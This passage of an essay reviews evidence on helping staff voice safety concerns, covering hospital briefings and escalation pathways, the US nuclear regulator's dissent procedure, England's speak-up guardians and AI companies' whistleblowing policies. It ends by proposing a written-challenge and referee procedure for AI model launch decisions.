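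The results for the briefing are more puzzling. In *Effects of structured intraoperative briefings on patient outcomes*, Tschan, Keller and colleagues (2021) followed 8,256 patients, with wound infections chosen in advance as the main outcome. Infections hardly changed, but deaths fell, and unplanned repeat operations fell from 6.4% to 4.8%. Because the main outcome hardly changed, chance or some other change in the hospitals becomes a more plausible explanation for the other improvements. A randomised trial of the briefing was due to finish in April 2026, according to Tundra Space's *STOP?*, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

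If the briefing does save lives, it may do so without making staff more willing to speak up, because an anaesthetist who knows what the surgeon is about to do can prepare for it without challenging anybody. Tschan, Timm-Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up*, questioned staff after 371 operations at three of the hospitals. Once surgeons gave briefings, anaesthesia staff rated how well informed they felt 0.73 points higher on a seven-point scale, but they rated their ease of speaking up only 0.34 points higher. Nurses and technicians also found it slightly easier to speak up.

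Surgical residents, the staff most similar to the juniors in other experiments, reported no change. Many already rated their ease of speaking up at about 6 out of 7, which left little room for improvement. They may also have been reluctant to admit hesitation, even in a confidential questionnaire, because the lead surgeon can influence their careers. The researchers asked only whether people could have spoken without hesitating, and did not record whether they had a concern or raised it.

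### Leaders who visit the wards

Some hospitals send executives to the wards to ask staff about safety. In one programme that Jones and colleagues describe, the hospital resolved 96% of the issues that staff raised on these visits, and 73% of the issues had not come up through other channels such as incident reports. The issues that other channels missed are good evidence that staff had been keeping useful information to themselves, or at least had no convenient way to report it. The share of participants who said they were reporting more incidents rose from 30% to 90.5% over six years, though these figures are self-reported.

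Elsewhere, staff complained that executives on these visits didn't take their concerns seriously, and in one British study the visits turned into inspections. In another study, 25 medical practices set up forums meant to let staff raise problems safely. Seven of the forums failed, and in each a leader, usually the physician or practice manager, kept control of the agenda or suppressed criticism, and staff gave up. Asking staff for their concerns and then not acting on them may be worse than not asking, because it gives everyone who attended fresh evidence that speaking up is futile.

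A larger programme tried to change the culture of ten American hospitals with workshops and shared online resources. Culture improved substantially in six, and death rates fell further in those six than in the other four. This is one of the few links between a more open culture and patients' survival, but the researchers couldn't choose at random which hospitals would improve. Good management might have made some hospitals both more open and safer.

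### A list of people to call

Sur, Besa and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway*, describe a failure that assertiveness training would not have prevented. At a 691-bed American hospital, a cardiologist prescribed a heart drug that was dangerous for the patient. Nurses and pharmacy staff knew this and objected emphatically, but he insisted, and the patient developed a life-threatening heart rhythm. After a review, the hospital blamed the lack of a clear way for nurses to take their concerns to someone above him in time.

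The hospital then drew up a pathway that listed, in order, the senior people staff could call immediately, with their phone numbers. All department heads supported it, and every nursing unit received training. A year later, the researchers began surveying about 1,400 eligible staff. Only around 9% replied, leaving 128 usable responses.

Of these 128 people, 89 had at some point worried that a doctor or other provider might harm a patient, and 48 of the 89 had hesitated because they didn't know whom to contact. Long-serving staff also reported this problem, which has little to do with courage. About a quarter of respondents had already used the pathway, and 79% said they would use it in future.

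But 47% of respondents were unsure how to use the pathway, and more than a third had never heard of it. People who answer a survey about a safety measure are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, so awareness across the hospital may have been even lower. Supervisors carried the full list, but the copies displayed at the nursing stations left out the telephone numbers, which made the pathway needlessly harder to use.

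Fewer than half of respondents said the pathway had made them more confident about reporting concerns, and one wrote that they always feared retaliation from the doctor in question. The researchers did not record how often staff called the people on the list or whether a call changed a decision, so it is unknown whether the pathway would have stopped the cardiologist.

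## Formal channels for dissent and whistleblowing

A formal dissent channel is a written procedure that lets staff disagree with a decision and entitles them to a reasoned reply. The hospital's escalation pathway gave nurses someone to call, but nobody had to answer them in writing. The US nuclear regulator has one of the most detailed dissent procedures. England's health service relies more on a person whose job is to help staff speak up. AI companies mostly offer whistleblowing policies, which suit reports of wrongdoing or danger better than honest technical disagreements.

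### How the nuclear regulator handles dissent

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses America's reactors. Its staff can formally dispute a technical decision by filing a non-concurrence while it is still in draft, or a Differing Professional Opinion once the agency has adopted a position. *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023) sets out the second procedure.

Almost any employee or contractor can file, alone or in a group, but should normally try to settle the matter informally with managers first. On the form, the filer describes the agency's position, explains why she disagrees, and says what could happen if the agency ignores her and what it could do instead. She also rates the issue's urgency, complexity and importance to safety, and can suggest people for the review panel.

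She can't file anonymously. If she wants confidentiality, a manager can agree to submit the form for her and relay messages, but a freedom-of-information request might still reveal her identity.

The panel normally has three members. If the dissenter proposed candidates, one member comes from her list. A senior manager or adviser chairs the panel, usually from a different office. Members should have no authority over her and, where possible, should not have taken part in the original decision. They and the dissenter agree on a written summary of the issues, which makes it harder for the panel to answer a weaker objection than the one she raised. Members are also supposed to ignore her qualifications and motives, which should help someone junior.

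But the panel only advises. The director of the office that produced the disputed document normally makes the decision, so the filer may have to persuade the person whose staff she is contradicting. The director must send the filer a written decision with reasons that an independent reader could follow. Employees, but not contractors, can appeal to the agency's executive director for operations, or to the commissioners if their office reports to the commissioners.

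The 2023 rules set these targets, which the agency has since shortened:

| Step | Target in business days |
|---|---|
| Screen the submission | 10 |
| Try to settle it informally | 10 |
| Appoint the panel | 10 |
| Panel investigates and reports | 75 |
| Director decides | 30 |
| Total | 135 |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps the case file for 30 years and lists closed cases on an internal website. If the employee who filed the case asks for the file to be published, managers decide whether to publish it. For example, the agency released the papers from a 2008 dispute over how it was closing a reactor safety issue, including the office director's response to the appeal (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2010). Employees can work on their cases during paid time, but they must still carry out the decisions they oppose.

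An answer that takes 135 business days, or 27 weeks, comes too late for many decisions. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a dispute at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, where one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The licence allowed the reactor to run for ten days with only one working generator. The NRC extended this to 21 days and then to 62, and staff filed differing opinions. On the 2023 timetable, an opinion filed on the first of those 62 days would have received an answer about four months after they ended, when it could improve later decisions but not the one in dispute.

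### Who files, and what happens to them

NRC staff use the two procedures about ten times a year or less, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), although the agency makes thousands of decisions. The agency has just under 3,000 employees, so that is at most three or four filings a year per 1,000 people. Mike King, the executive director for operations, says the vast majority of decisions don't need the process. The low number could mean that staff settle most disputes informally, as the rules intend, or that they are afraid to file.

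Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a survey of staff who had filed objections. Three quarters reported poor performance reviews afterward, 63% felt excluded from work activities, 25% thought they had missed a promotion and 25% reported verbal abuse. Only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. The inspector general's office confirmed several of the complaints about reviews, so at least some of the retaliation was real.

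The percentages are less reliable because, with so few filings a year, the survey must have been small. Figures of 75%, 63% and 25% would fit six, five and two people out of eight saying yes, although a larger group could also produce them.

The agency's enforcement office later led a study of reprisals, which led to a similar dispute. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* points out that every 2016 respondent who had filed a differing opinion reported negative consequences. But it concludes only that "at least one worker" felt this way, so there may have been only one such respondent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations* replies that the study was not a consensus product or the agency's final analysis. It adds that staff surveys had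 found neutral to slightly positive trends in willingness to use the programme.

Both accounts could be right. Most staff have never filed, so their willingness to file is weak evidence of how managers treat people who do. The agency acted on seven of the study's nine recommendations, and by 2023 it had a separate procedure for claims of retaliation.

### Faster answers, and who decides what matters

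In March 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cut its target for resolving differing opinions from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. Non-concurrences had been taking 59 days, and the agency now aims to complete them in 11 to 15. In two trial runs, staff resolved them in an average of 7.5 days, according to Nuclear News. Reviewers now work on a case full-time instead of alongside their other duties, and the agency won't reopen an issue it has already addressed.

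It also ranks each dissent by its importance to safety and gives the more important ones more resources. Congress had asked for the process to be proportionate. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) put improvements to the process on the agenda of a workshop with former commissioners and agency staff. King said the agency shouldn't spend "years resolving an issue if it's not that important", and that the changes won't make reviews less thorough.

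A faster answer is much more useful to someone who objects before a deadline. But the disagreement is often about how much the issue matters. Lab managers screening the hypothetical evaluator's complaint might rank it low because they already believed six days of testing was enough. Two trial runs also can't show whether a panel that once had 75 days will still find a subtle error in two or three weeks.

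Written dissents can also be useful to outsiders, who can request them more easily than objections that staff made only in conversation. In a September 2026 letter, two senior Democrats in Congress asked the NRC for every non-concurrence and differing opinion about its current reforms, along with management's responses (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

### England's Freedom to Speak Up Guardians

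England's guardians were created in response to a hospital scandal. Robert Francis, a barrister, led a public inquiry into appalling care at the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust, where managers had ignored warnings from staff. After the inquiry reported in 2013, he then led a review of how the National Health Service (NHS) treats staff who raise concerns. In 2015 that review recommended that every trust appoint someone staff could go to with their concerns.

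A guardian has no power to overrule a doctor or manager. According to *Being a Freedom to Speak Up Guardian*, from the National Guardian's Office, guardians make sure that people who speak up are thanked and told what happened as a result. This feedback addresses one reason speaking up can seem futile, because people who never hear back may assume that nobody did anything.

The National Guardian's Office's *Every Voice Counts* (2026) reports that there are more than 1,500 guardians. They handled about 32,000 cases in the year to March 2024, or about 21 per 1,000 people in a workforce of around 1.5 million. That is roughly six times the NRC's rate, but much of the difference comes from what people report. Only about a fifth of the guardians' cases, or around four per 1,000 people, involved patient safety, and many of the others were about colleagues' behaviour.

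In about 4% of cases, staff said they had suffered for speaking up. That is far below the NRC survey's figures, but it amounts to some 1,300 cases a year. The figure may be too low, because a bad review or a missed promotion can come after the guardian has closed the case. It also excludes staff who feared retaliation too much to approach a guardian.

The national office that trained and supported the guardians was due to close by the end of June 2026. According to NHS England's *Future of Freedom to Speak Up*, its work would pass to the health department, the care regulator, NHS England and the organisations that provide care. The National Guardian's Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Guardian role will remain part of NHS Standard* (2025) confirms that the standard NHS contract for 2026/27 still includes the guardian role. But guardians often work for the organisation whose managers they have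 to challenge, and the closure removes a national body whose main job was to support them.

### What AI companies offer

OpenAI first published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* raises the question of how much of this was public relations, since the policy followed a damaging public row. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* still found no published whistleblowing policy at Anthropic. By July 2026, when the institute published its next index, Anthropic had one too, but the other seven companies in the index did not.

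OpenAI's policy on raising concerns covers AI safety, the law and company rules. OpenAI (2026) says in its announcement of the January 2026 revision that staff can report concerns on an anonymous line at any hour instead of going to a manager. The compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and some issues go to the board's audit committee. Staff may also report to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general.

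Apart from these protected disclosures, employees may not reveal trade secrets. The limit is reasonable, but a researcher who isn't sure what counts as a secret may hesitate to report anything technical. She may hesitate even more if the security team could see her report, especially after the October 2026 dismissals for mishandling sensitive information.

Anthropic's published policy covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. Its *Voluntary Commitments* lists an anonymous channel for reporting them, an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a forum for suggesting safety improvements. An evaluator could use the anonymous channel if a shortened test broke the framework. If the framework didn't specify the test's length, the forum might suit her better, but she would be making a suggestion rather than a complaint.

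The Future of Life Institute scored both policies out of ten on 29 items, including these:

| Item | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Protects many kinds of people, such as former staff and contractors | 7 | 9 |
| Lets investigators and anonymous reporters exchange messages | 0 | 10 |
| Has a separate route for complaints about executives | 10 | 0 |
| Explains how to report to outside authorities | 10 | 10 |
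| Uses a provably independent person or team to receive reports | 3 | 5 |
| Acknowledges a report within seven days | 10 | 0 |
| Gives feedback within three months | 10 | 0 |
| Allows an appeal | 0 | 0 |

The separate route for complaints about executives is probably the most valuable of these for a junior researcher who disputes a chief executive's decision. Anthropic scored nothing for it, but its investigators can ask an anonymous reporter for more detail, which they may well need if the complaint is about a complicated test. Neither company scored anything for a right of appeal, which NRC employees have.

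California law fills some of these gaps. It requires large developers to give staff who assess catastrophic risks an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, with monthly updates on the investigation. Anthropic therefore can't legally leave such a report unanswered for months, even though it scored zero for feedback.

Google's code of conduct provides reporting channels and promises no retaliation, but the company has no public whistleblowing policy. Meta keeps its policy internal and told the institute that it was developing a procedure for AI risks. All reports under that procedure would ultimately reach the chief AI officer, among others. The officer would have the power to act on them, but this arrangement could discourage a junior researcher from reporting a concern about the officer's own decision.

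### What the scores measure

The institute took its items from an international standard on whistleblowing, the International Chamber of Commerce's guidelines, and the European Union's whistleblowing directive, and it added some about AI. It averaged the items within five areas and then averaged the areas. Of the four highest-scoring companies, OpenAI did best on channels and the other three did best on AI safety provisions. None scored above 2 on governance and quality assurance, which includes checking whether the system works.

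| Area | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and coverage | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Investigation | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Governance and quality assurance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| AI safety provisions | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 |

xAI scored 1.0 overall, Alibaba and Mistral 0.5 each, and DeepSeek and Z.ai nothing.

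The overall scores of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are too close to rank the companies with confidence. The scores also average all areas equally, so strong wording about AI safety can offset weak investigations. A researcher who expects nobody to look into her complaint would care much more about the investigations than about the wording.

A zero means only that the institute found no evidence. Z.ai, for example, skipped the whistleblowing questions in the company survey. OpenAI's zero for exchanging messages with anonymous reporters might mean that its reporting line can't do this, or that the documents don't mention it. High scores may overstate what a company does. Google's score rests largely on its own survey answers, and the institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

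The institute also campaigns for strict regulation of AI, and its index includes an indicator for companies that endorse a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. That indicator is in a different part of the index and doesn't affect the whistleblowing scores. Seven outside experts graded the companies overall, but the institute's staff scored the 29 items with support from AIWI, which campaigns for whistleblowers. Both organisations have an interest in finding the policies inadequate. But because the institute publishes its criteria and item scores, a company can point to the clause it thinks the staff misread.

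SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' safety frameworks, included speak-up culture in its December 2025 rating, which is based on what companies write in their published documents. A written commitment has some value, because an employee can quote it to a manager and a journalist can quote it after a dismissal. But a document can't show whether an evaluator believes the promise, or what happened to the last person who relied on it. If SaferAI and the institute both praise the same clause, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both are reading the same promise.

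### A channel that exists only on paper

A company can publish an excellent policy that nobody uses, or that produces no answers when someone uses it. The NRC forbids managers to count a differing opinion against someone in a performance review, which had happened to some staff before 2014. Many of the staff surveyed about the hospital's escalation pathway had never heard of it. The Future of Life Institute describes Meta's scores for policy quality as reasonable but undermined by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement and other suppression of dissent.

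Companies can reply that a published policy matters less than whether managers follow it, and that preparing internal documents for release takes time and invites misreadings. They can also argue that few formal reports are a good sign if staff settle most concerns with their managers. These points are fair, but they are better reasons against publishing more policy documents than against publishing results, since companies have the records to show whether their systems work.

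AIWI is campaigning for companies to publish both their whistleblowing policies and evidence that their whistleblowing systems work. According to the Future of Life Institute, Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens are among the large companies that already publish whistleblowing statistics every year. All nine AI companies assessed scored zero for regularly measuring whether their systems work.

### Figures that would settle it

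The number of safety reports per employee is the easiest figure to publish, but it is easy to misread without an estimate of how many employees had concerns. Suppose 20 of a lab's 5,000 employees file safety reports in a year, or four per 1,000. If an anonymous survey suggests that 25 people had a serious concern that their manager didn't resolve, 80% of them used the channel. If it suggests 150 people did, only 13% used it. The lab would need to publish the survey result with the number of reports so that readers could tell the difference.

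Any measure of reply time should also cover how often the reply came before the decision took effect. OpenAI earned full marks for promising feedback within three months, but a reply that takes three months is useless to an evaluator whose model launches next week. A company could publish its median reply time and the share of complaints about pending launches that it answered before the launch.

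A company might uphold a small share of complaints because staff raise weak ones or because investigators side with executives. To find out which, an outside reviewer could re-examine a random sample of rejected complaints without knowing who made them. The company should also report how many upheld complaints changed a decision, since an investigator can agree with an evaluator's complaint without the launch date changing.

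The share of reporters still employed a year later is the best simple check on retaliation, as long as the company compares them with similar colleagues who didn't report. Suppose 40 people report and 85% of comparable staff stay for the following year. With no retaliation, about 34 of the 40 should stay, but chance alone could easily produce any number from 30 to 38:

40 × (0.85 ± 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 40)) ≈ 30 to 38

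Retaliation against three or four people could therefore go unnoticed. A lab with only ten people reporting concerns would learn almost nothing from a single year of data, so labs may need to combine several years or pool their figures with other labs. They should also compare pay, reviews and promotions. None of the nine companies earned any points for checking for retaliation during the year after an investigation.

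Small numbers also make people easy to identify. If a lab announces that its only safety complaint of the year failed and that the person who made it has left, colleagues will probably know who it was. An outside auditor could check the individual records in confidence and publish combined totals for several labs.

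## Which measures transfer to AI labs

Hospitals and airlines designed most of their measures against silence for small teams in one room, facing a danger everyone could see. Deciding to launch a model takes longer, involves many more people and puts nobody in the room at obvious risk. Some of these measures should work nearly as well in labs as in hospitals, but others depend on conditions that labs don't yet meet.

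### An operating theatre and a launch decision

| Feature | Operating theatre | Launch decision | Measures that depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Often minutes | Days to months | Scripted phrases suit minutes; written dissent needs days |
| Standard of error | Often agreed | Rarely agreed | Checklists, a right to stop |
| Harm | Usually visible soon | Delayed and hard to trace | Leaders who invite disagreement, written dissent |
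| Professional licence | Doctors and nurses need one | None | A right to stop, outside reporting |
| People involved | One team | Many teams | Briefings, scripted phrases |
| Who is at risk | A patient everyone can see | The public | Assigned critics, who can speak for people not in the room |
| Outside scrutiny | Inspectors, courts and families | Mostly secrecy | Anonymous lines, outside reporting |

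The extra time helps because the evaluator can write down her concern and wait a day for an answer, which a clinician can't do while a patient's oxygen level is falling.

The evaluator's biggest handicap is having no agreed standard to cite. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, partly because the frameworks use words like "severe" without a way to measure severity. A lab can fix part of this itself by agreeing on a minimum test, even while scientists disagree about the ideal one.

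When harm is delayed, senior leaders have more trouble learning whose warnings to trust. If a surgeon ignores a warning and the patient bleeds, everyone in the room quickly finds out who was right. But when a model helps someone make a weapon two years after launch, people may never connect the resulting attack to a safety test that was cut short. Junior researchers with good judgement therefore have few chances to earn a reputation for it, but a written record of their warnings gives them at least one.

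A nurse's licence gives her some support from outside the hospital. She can cite a professional duty to speak up, and she can report a reckless doctor to a body that can end his career, but no licensing body has that power over the chief executive of an AI lab.

Hospitals also make slow decisions, such as whether to keep offering an operation with poor results, and these are more like a lab's decision about a launch. But the randomised experiments were mostly about emergencies and single operations.

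### Phrases, invitations and checklists

Scripted phrases are probably the least useful of the hospital measures. They help a trainee who is sure about an error but has only seconds to find the words, and even there, trials of the training gave mixed results. The evaluator has plenty of time to find words, but she lacks a standard to point to and a listener who can move the date. The two-challenge rule is still worth keeping, because people can give up after one objection as easily by email as in person.

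The evidence is stronger for inviting disagreement. The encouraging surgeon got far more objections than the discouraging one, although in the anaesthesia experiments a friendly manner had little effect without a clear invitation. A team lead could do this immediately by asking "What's missing from this test?" before giving an opinion. This works only if the lead can still change something. Once a chief executive has publicly announced a date, an invitation to disagree with it may sound insincere.

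Surgical checklists had much less effect across Ontario than in the hospitals that first tried them. A lab's version would need items that anyone can verify, such as "the team tested a version that almost never refuses", because a busy manager can tick "testing was adequate" without looking. A pre-launch briefing, in which the lead says what the team skipped and asks for concerns, requires the people who ran the tests to attend, but they may often be absent when a launch involves many teams.

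### A right to stop

A right to stop does the most to make speaking up worthwhile, because it gives a junior some power over the outcome. The surgery students had this right in practice, since they held the instrument. No trial seems to have compared juniors with and without a formal right to stop.

At a lab with hundreds of safety staff, giving each of them an unlimited veto would let any one person block every launch. A hold of a few days, which someone else must then confirm or lift, is more realistic. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends letting technical staff as well as leaders trigger an emergency pause. The proposal draws on expert interviews but has not been tested, and it was written for a hypothetical project run by the US government.

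AI labs aren't close to giving junior staff the right to stop work. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to delay in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors, and says it would "strongly consider" pausing in others. Both versions bind the company as a whole, and neither gives junior staff the right to stop work themselves.

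### Assigned critics

A manager can assign someone to disagree instead of waiting for somebody brave to speak up. The Catholic Church did this from 1587 to 1983 by appointing a devil's advocate to argue against each proposed saint.

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that asking someone to play devil's advocate works and tested it in two experiments, which she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, people in groups of four, separated by partitions, discussed by computer how much to pay an injured person. Everyone favoured a low sum. The computer then showed them scripted arguments from a group member who wanted a high one. All participants saw the same arguments, but some believed that this was the member's real opinion, while others knew that the experimenter had asked the member to play devil's advocate.

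People who faced a real dissenter considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view.

The second experiment, published in 2001, tested whether a better devil's advocate would help. Groups discussed a management problem while an accomplice typed objections from a script. Participants either didn't know what the devil's advocate really thought, knew she disagreed with the script, or knew she agreed with it. None of the three versions significantly changed the number or quality of the solutions participants proposed afterwards. Only the authentic dissenter, using the same script, led people to think of more solutions and more creative ones. Being asked to dissent apparently cancelled the benefit, even when the devil's advocate agreed with the objections.

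Employees and managers reacted similarly. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) put 201 of them into groups of three. When members genuinely disagreed, they were less prone to look only for information that supported their preferred option. Genuine disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did.

In the cost-benefit model, rotating the job of critic among juniors lowers both the risk of retaliation and the chance of changing the decision. Colleagues can hardly blame a junior for doing what her manager asked, but for the same reason they can assume she doesn't mean her criticism.

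I would not write off assigned critics completely, though.

 

Nemeth's experiments measured how people thought and how many ideas they had, not whether groups corrected mistakes. Someone assigned to criticize can correctly point out a missing test run even if they have no doubts of their own. A lab could therefore sensibly assign someone to look for factual gaps, as long as it doesn't treat that person as a substitute for colleagues with real doubts.

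Some researchers have tried giving the role to an AI. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), 48 people worked in groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". When an AI argued against the majority, participants were more satisfied with the discussion and its outcome, and the juniors' satisfaction improved notably. Lee, Hwang and colleagues repeated the idea with 24 such groups in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026). Juniors' satisfaction with the process rose again, from an average of 3.79 to 4.92, but they apparently gained no more influence, since about 80% of final decisions across the experiment matched what the seniors wanted.

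### Anonymous lines

Lee and colleagues also tested a form of anonymity. In some groups, the junior could send the AI a private message, which it reworded and posted as its own, mixed with arguments it had generated. Although the seniors couldn't tell which arguments came from the junior, juniors' ratings of their psychological safety fell from 4.25 to 3.17, and they felt more marginalised.

Interviews suggest that the messages were easier to ignore because they came from an AI. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," and the juniors then watched the group brush aside their opinions. Only about a dozen juniors used the relay, none had a real career at stake, and people may take an unsigned human complaint more seriously than a chatbot's message. But the result supports the worry that hiding the speaker can lead people to give the message less weight.

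An anonymous line also needs a group large enough that the person reporting can't be easily identified, and a recipient who can act. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer runs its policy, which gives staff more than one possible recipient, including an executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. This is a good rule, and it would be better if it also covered complaints about the chief executive.

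### Written dissent and outside reporting

Written dissent with a reasoned reply suits the slow pace of a launch. The nuclear regulator has shown that a technical agency can run such a system, but not that the system improves decisions. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a dissent channel should have to resolve concerns rather than just record them, and that it should let a surrogate argue the case so the dissenter stays anonymous. A surrogate with some seniority might also avoid the problem with the AI relay.

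Anthropic has part of such a system. Its staff can criticise drafts of its Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive this feedback before they approve the report. It then goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. An evaluator's criticism could therefore reach the board in writing. But the reports come out every three to six months rather than with each launch, and the procedure doesn't include a reply to the critic.

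Outside reporting depends on legal protection and on a recipient who understands the subject. Bommasani and colleagues note that whistleblower protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones, while private companies build most of the large models. Recipients are becoming better qualified. OpenAI has invited in four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which all know how to test a model. An evaluator could explain a missing run to them in five minutes, whereas an official in an attorney general's office might need weeks to judge whether it mattered.

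### Verdicts

| Measure | Evidence | Condition it needs | Do labs meet it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted phrases | Mixed trials | A clear error and little time | Rarely | Keep only the second challenge |
| Leaders who invite disagreement | One small experiment with a large effect, two unclear ones | A leader who can still change the plan | Team leads often do | Adopt, but don't rely on it |
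| Checklists and briefings | Large early benefit, little in Ontario | Items anyone can verify, and a willing senior | Not yet | Adopt with a minimum test |
| Right to stop | No direct trial | A clear trigger and a quick review | No | Try it as a short hold |
| Assigned critics | Weaker than real dissenters | Listeners who take the role seriously | Unknown | Use to find factual gaps |
| Anonymous lines | Little evidence on decisions | A large group and a recipient with power | Partly | Keep as a backup |
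| Written dissent with a reply | Long use, no trial | An independent judge and an answer before launch | No | Adopt with short deadlines |
| Outside reporting | Cases and indirect evidence | Legal protection and an expert recipient | Partly | Keep as a last resort |

### A protocol for the six-day test

The most promising parts of these measures fit together into one procedure:

1. Before anyone sets a launch date, the lab writes down the minimum test for each dangerous capability.
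2. Whenever a team changes its test plan or gets its results, each member writes a short judgement before the lead speaks.
3. Anyone who thinks the test falls short can challenge it twice in writing. Each recipient has one working day to reply with reasons.
4. If the second reply doesn't settle the matter, it goes automatically to a referee outside the launch chain, who can hold the launch for as long as the missing work would take.

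In the evaluator's case, the minimum test includes the run on a model that almost never refuses and the follow-up with biologists. On the first of the six days, her lead circulates the shortened plan and asks for written judgements. She writes that two required parts are missing and estimates a 40% chance that a full test would cross the threshold. Her lead replies the next day that there is no time. She sends the second challenge to the Safety Advisory Group, which answers on the third day that the automated questions are enough. The case then goes to the referee with three days left. The referee can hold the launch for up to 15 days, the time the lead cut from the original three weeks.

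The junior researcher only has to show that the test is shorter than the lab had agreed, not that the model is dangerous. Detert and Edmondson found an unspoken rule against going over a boss's head, but she doesn't have to decide whether to break it, because the procedure already requires her concern to go above her lead. Everyone on the team writes a judgement, so she doesn't stand out just for writing one.

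The written judgements have some experimental support. *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment in which 135 groups of three chose between four job candidates and had to combine what each member knew to find the best one. Groups whose members favoured different candidates at the start chose better than groups that began in agreement. Writing opinions down can stop a group from hiding such disagreement, though it can't create it. A single doubt may bring out others. Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist, in *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that the majority's power lies in its unanimity, and that one challenger frees other people even when the challenger is wrong.

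Nobody appears to have tested the four steps together. The last step has the least evidence behind it and depends heavily on who the referee is. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers are a good starting point because they bar the reviewers, and anyone above them in their organisation, from having a financial interest in the company. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors cover conflicts of interest and how to resolve disputes. But executives at both companies normally have the final say on a launch, so a lab would have to give the referee a power that no outsider has now.

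### How a founder could still defeat it

The easiest way for a founder to get around the procedure is to set a weak minimum standard. A founder who wants to launch in six days can approve a standard that takes five days to meet, and the evaluator would then have no rule to cite against the launch. A founder could also claim that the procedure doesn't apply because the release is a "preview" or a minor update.

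Leaders can change even a strong standard. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Requiring board approval is a real check as long as the board is willing to refuse.

A founder could also eliminate the referee's job in a reorganisation, so the referee would not be very independent. In the disputed case of OpenAI's preparedness team, the company gave the team's work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Few companies have anyone in a comparable position. Stelling and colleagues scored seven of the twelve companies at 0% for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in any detail.

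Finally, a founder could overrule the referee. The lab could make this embarrassing by requiring the board to approve any such decision in writing and tell the outside assessors. But OpenAI's board found in 2023 that formal power over a founder may not last a week when most of the staff take the founder's side. The procedure protects much better against a hurried executive who hasn't thought about the missing run than against a determined one who has.

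### Objections

**False alarms.** Juniors will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a lab holds 100 reviews a year, 10 of which contain a serious flaw. Staff refer 80% of the flawed ones to the referee and 10% of the sound ones:

flawed: 10 × 0.8 = 8

sound: 90 × 0.1 = 9

More than half of the 17 referrals would be false alarms. If each false alarm took three working days to check, together they would take 27 days of the referee's time a year, which a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford to pay for. Nemeth's experiments also suggest that real dissent improves other people's thinking even when the dissenter is mistaken. The greater danger is that leaders stop listening after several false alarms, so the lab should track which kinds of complaint the referee upholds and use that record to improve the minimum test.

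**Delay under competition.** If a lab waits 15 days, a rival may launch first. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's revised framework would let it consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. Labs can tolerate some delay. OpenAI put a large training run on hold in August 2026, but its leaders chose that pause themselves. No company can fully solve this problem alone. A common minimum test, set by law or by agreement between labs, would at least impose the same delay on everyone. According to Bot Mutiny, former OpenAI safety writer David Robinson likewise concluded that stronger incentives for safety have to come from outside the company.

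Someone could steal or leak a written challenge. But the evaluator's note only needs to name the missing run, and the lab can store it with the test results, which are more sensitive. Anthropic commits to sharing its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, so it evidently considers the risk of leaks manageable. Lawyers may worry more about a court obtaining the notes after a disaster. That possibility is bad for the company, but it also gives executives a reason to take the notes seriously.

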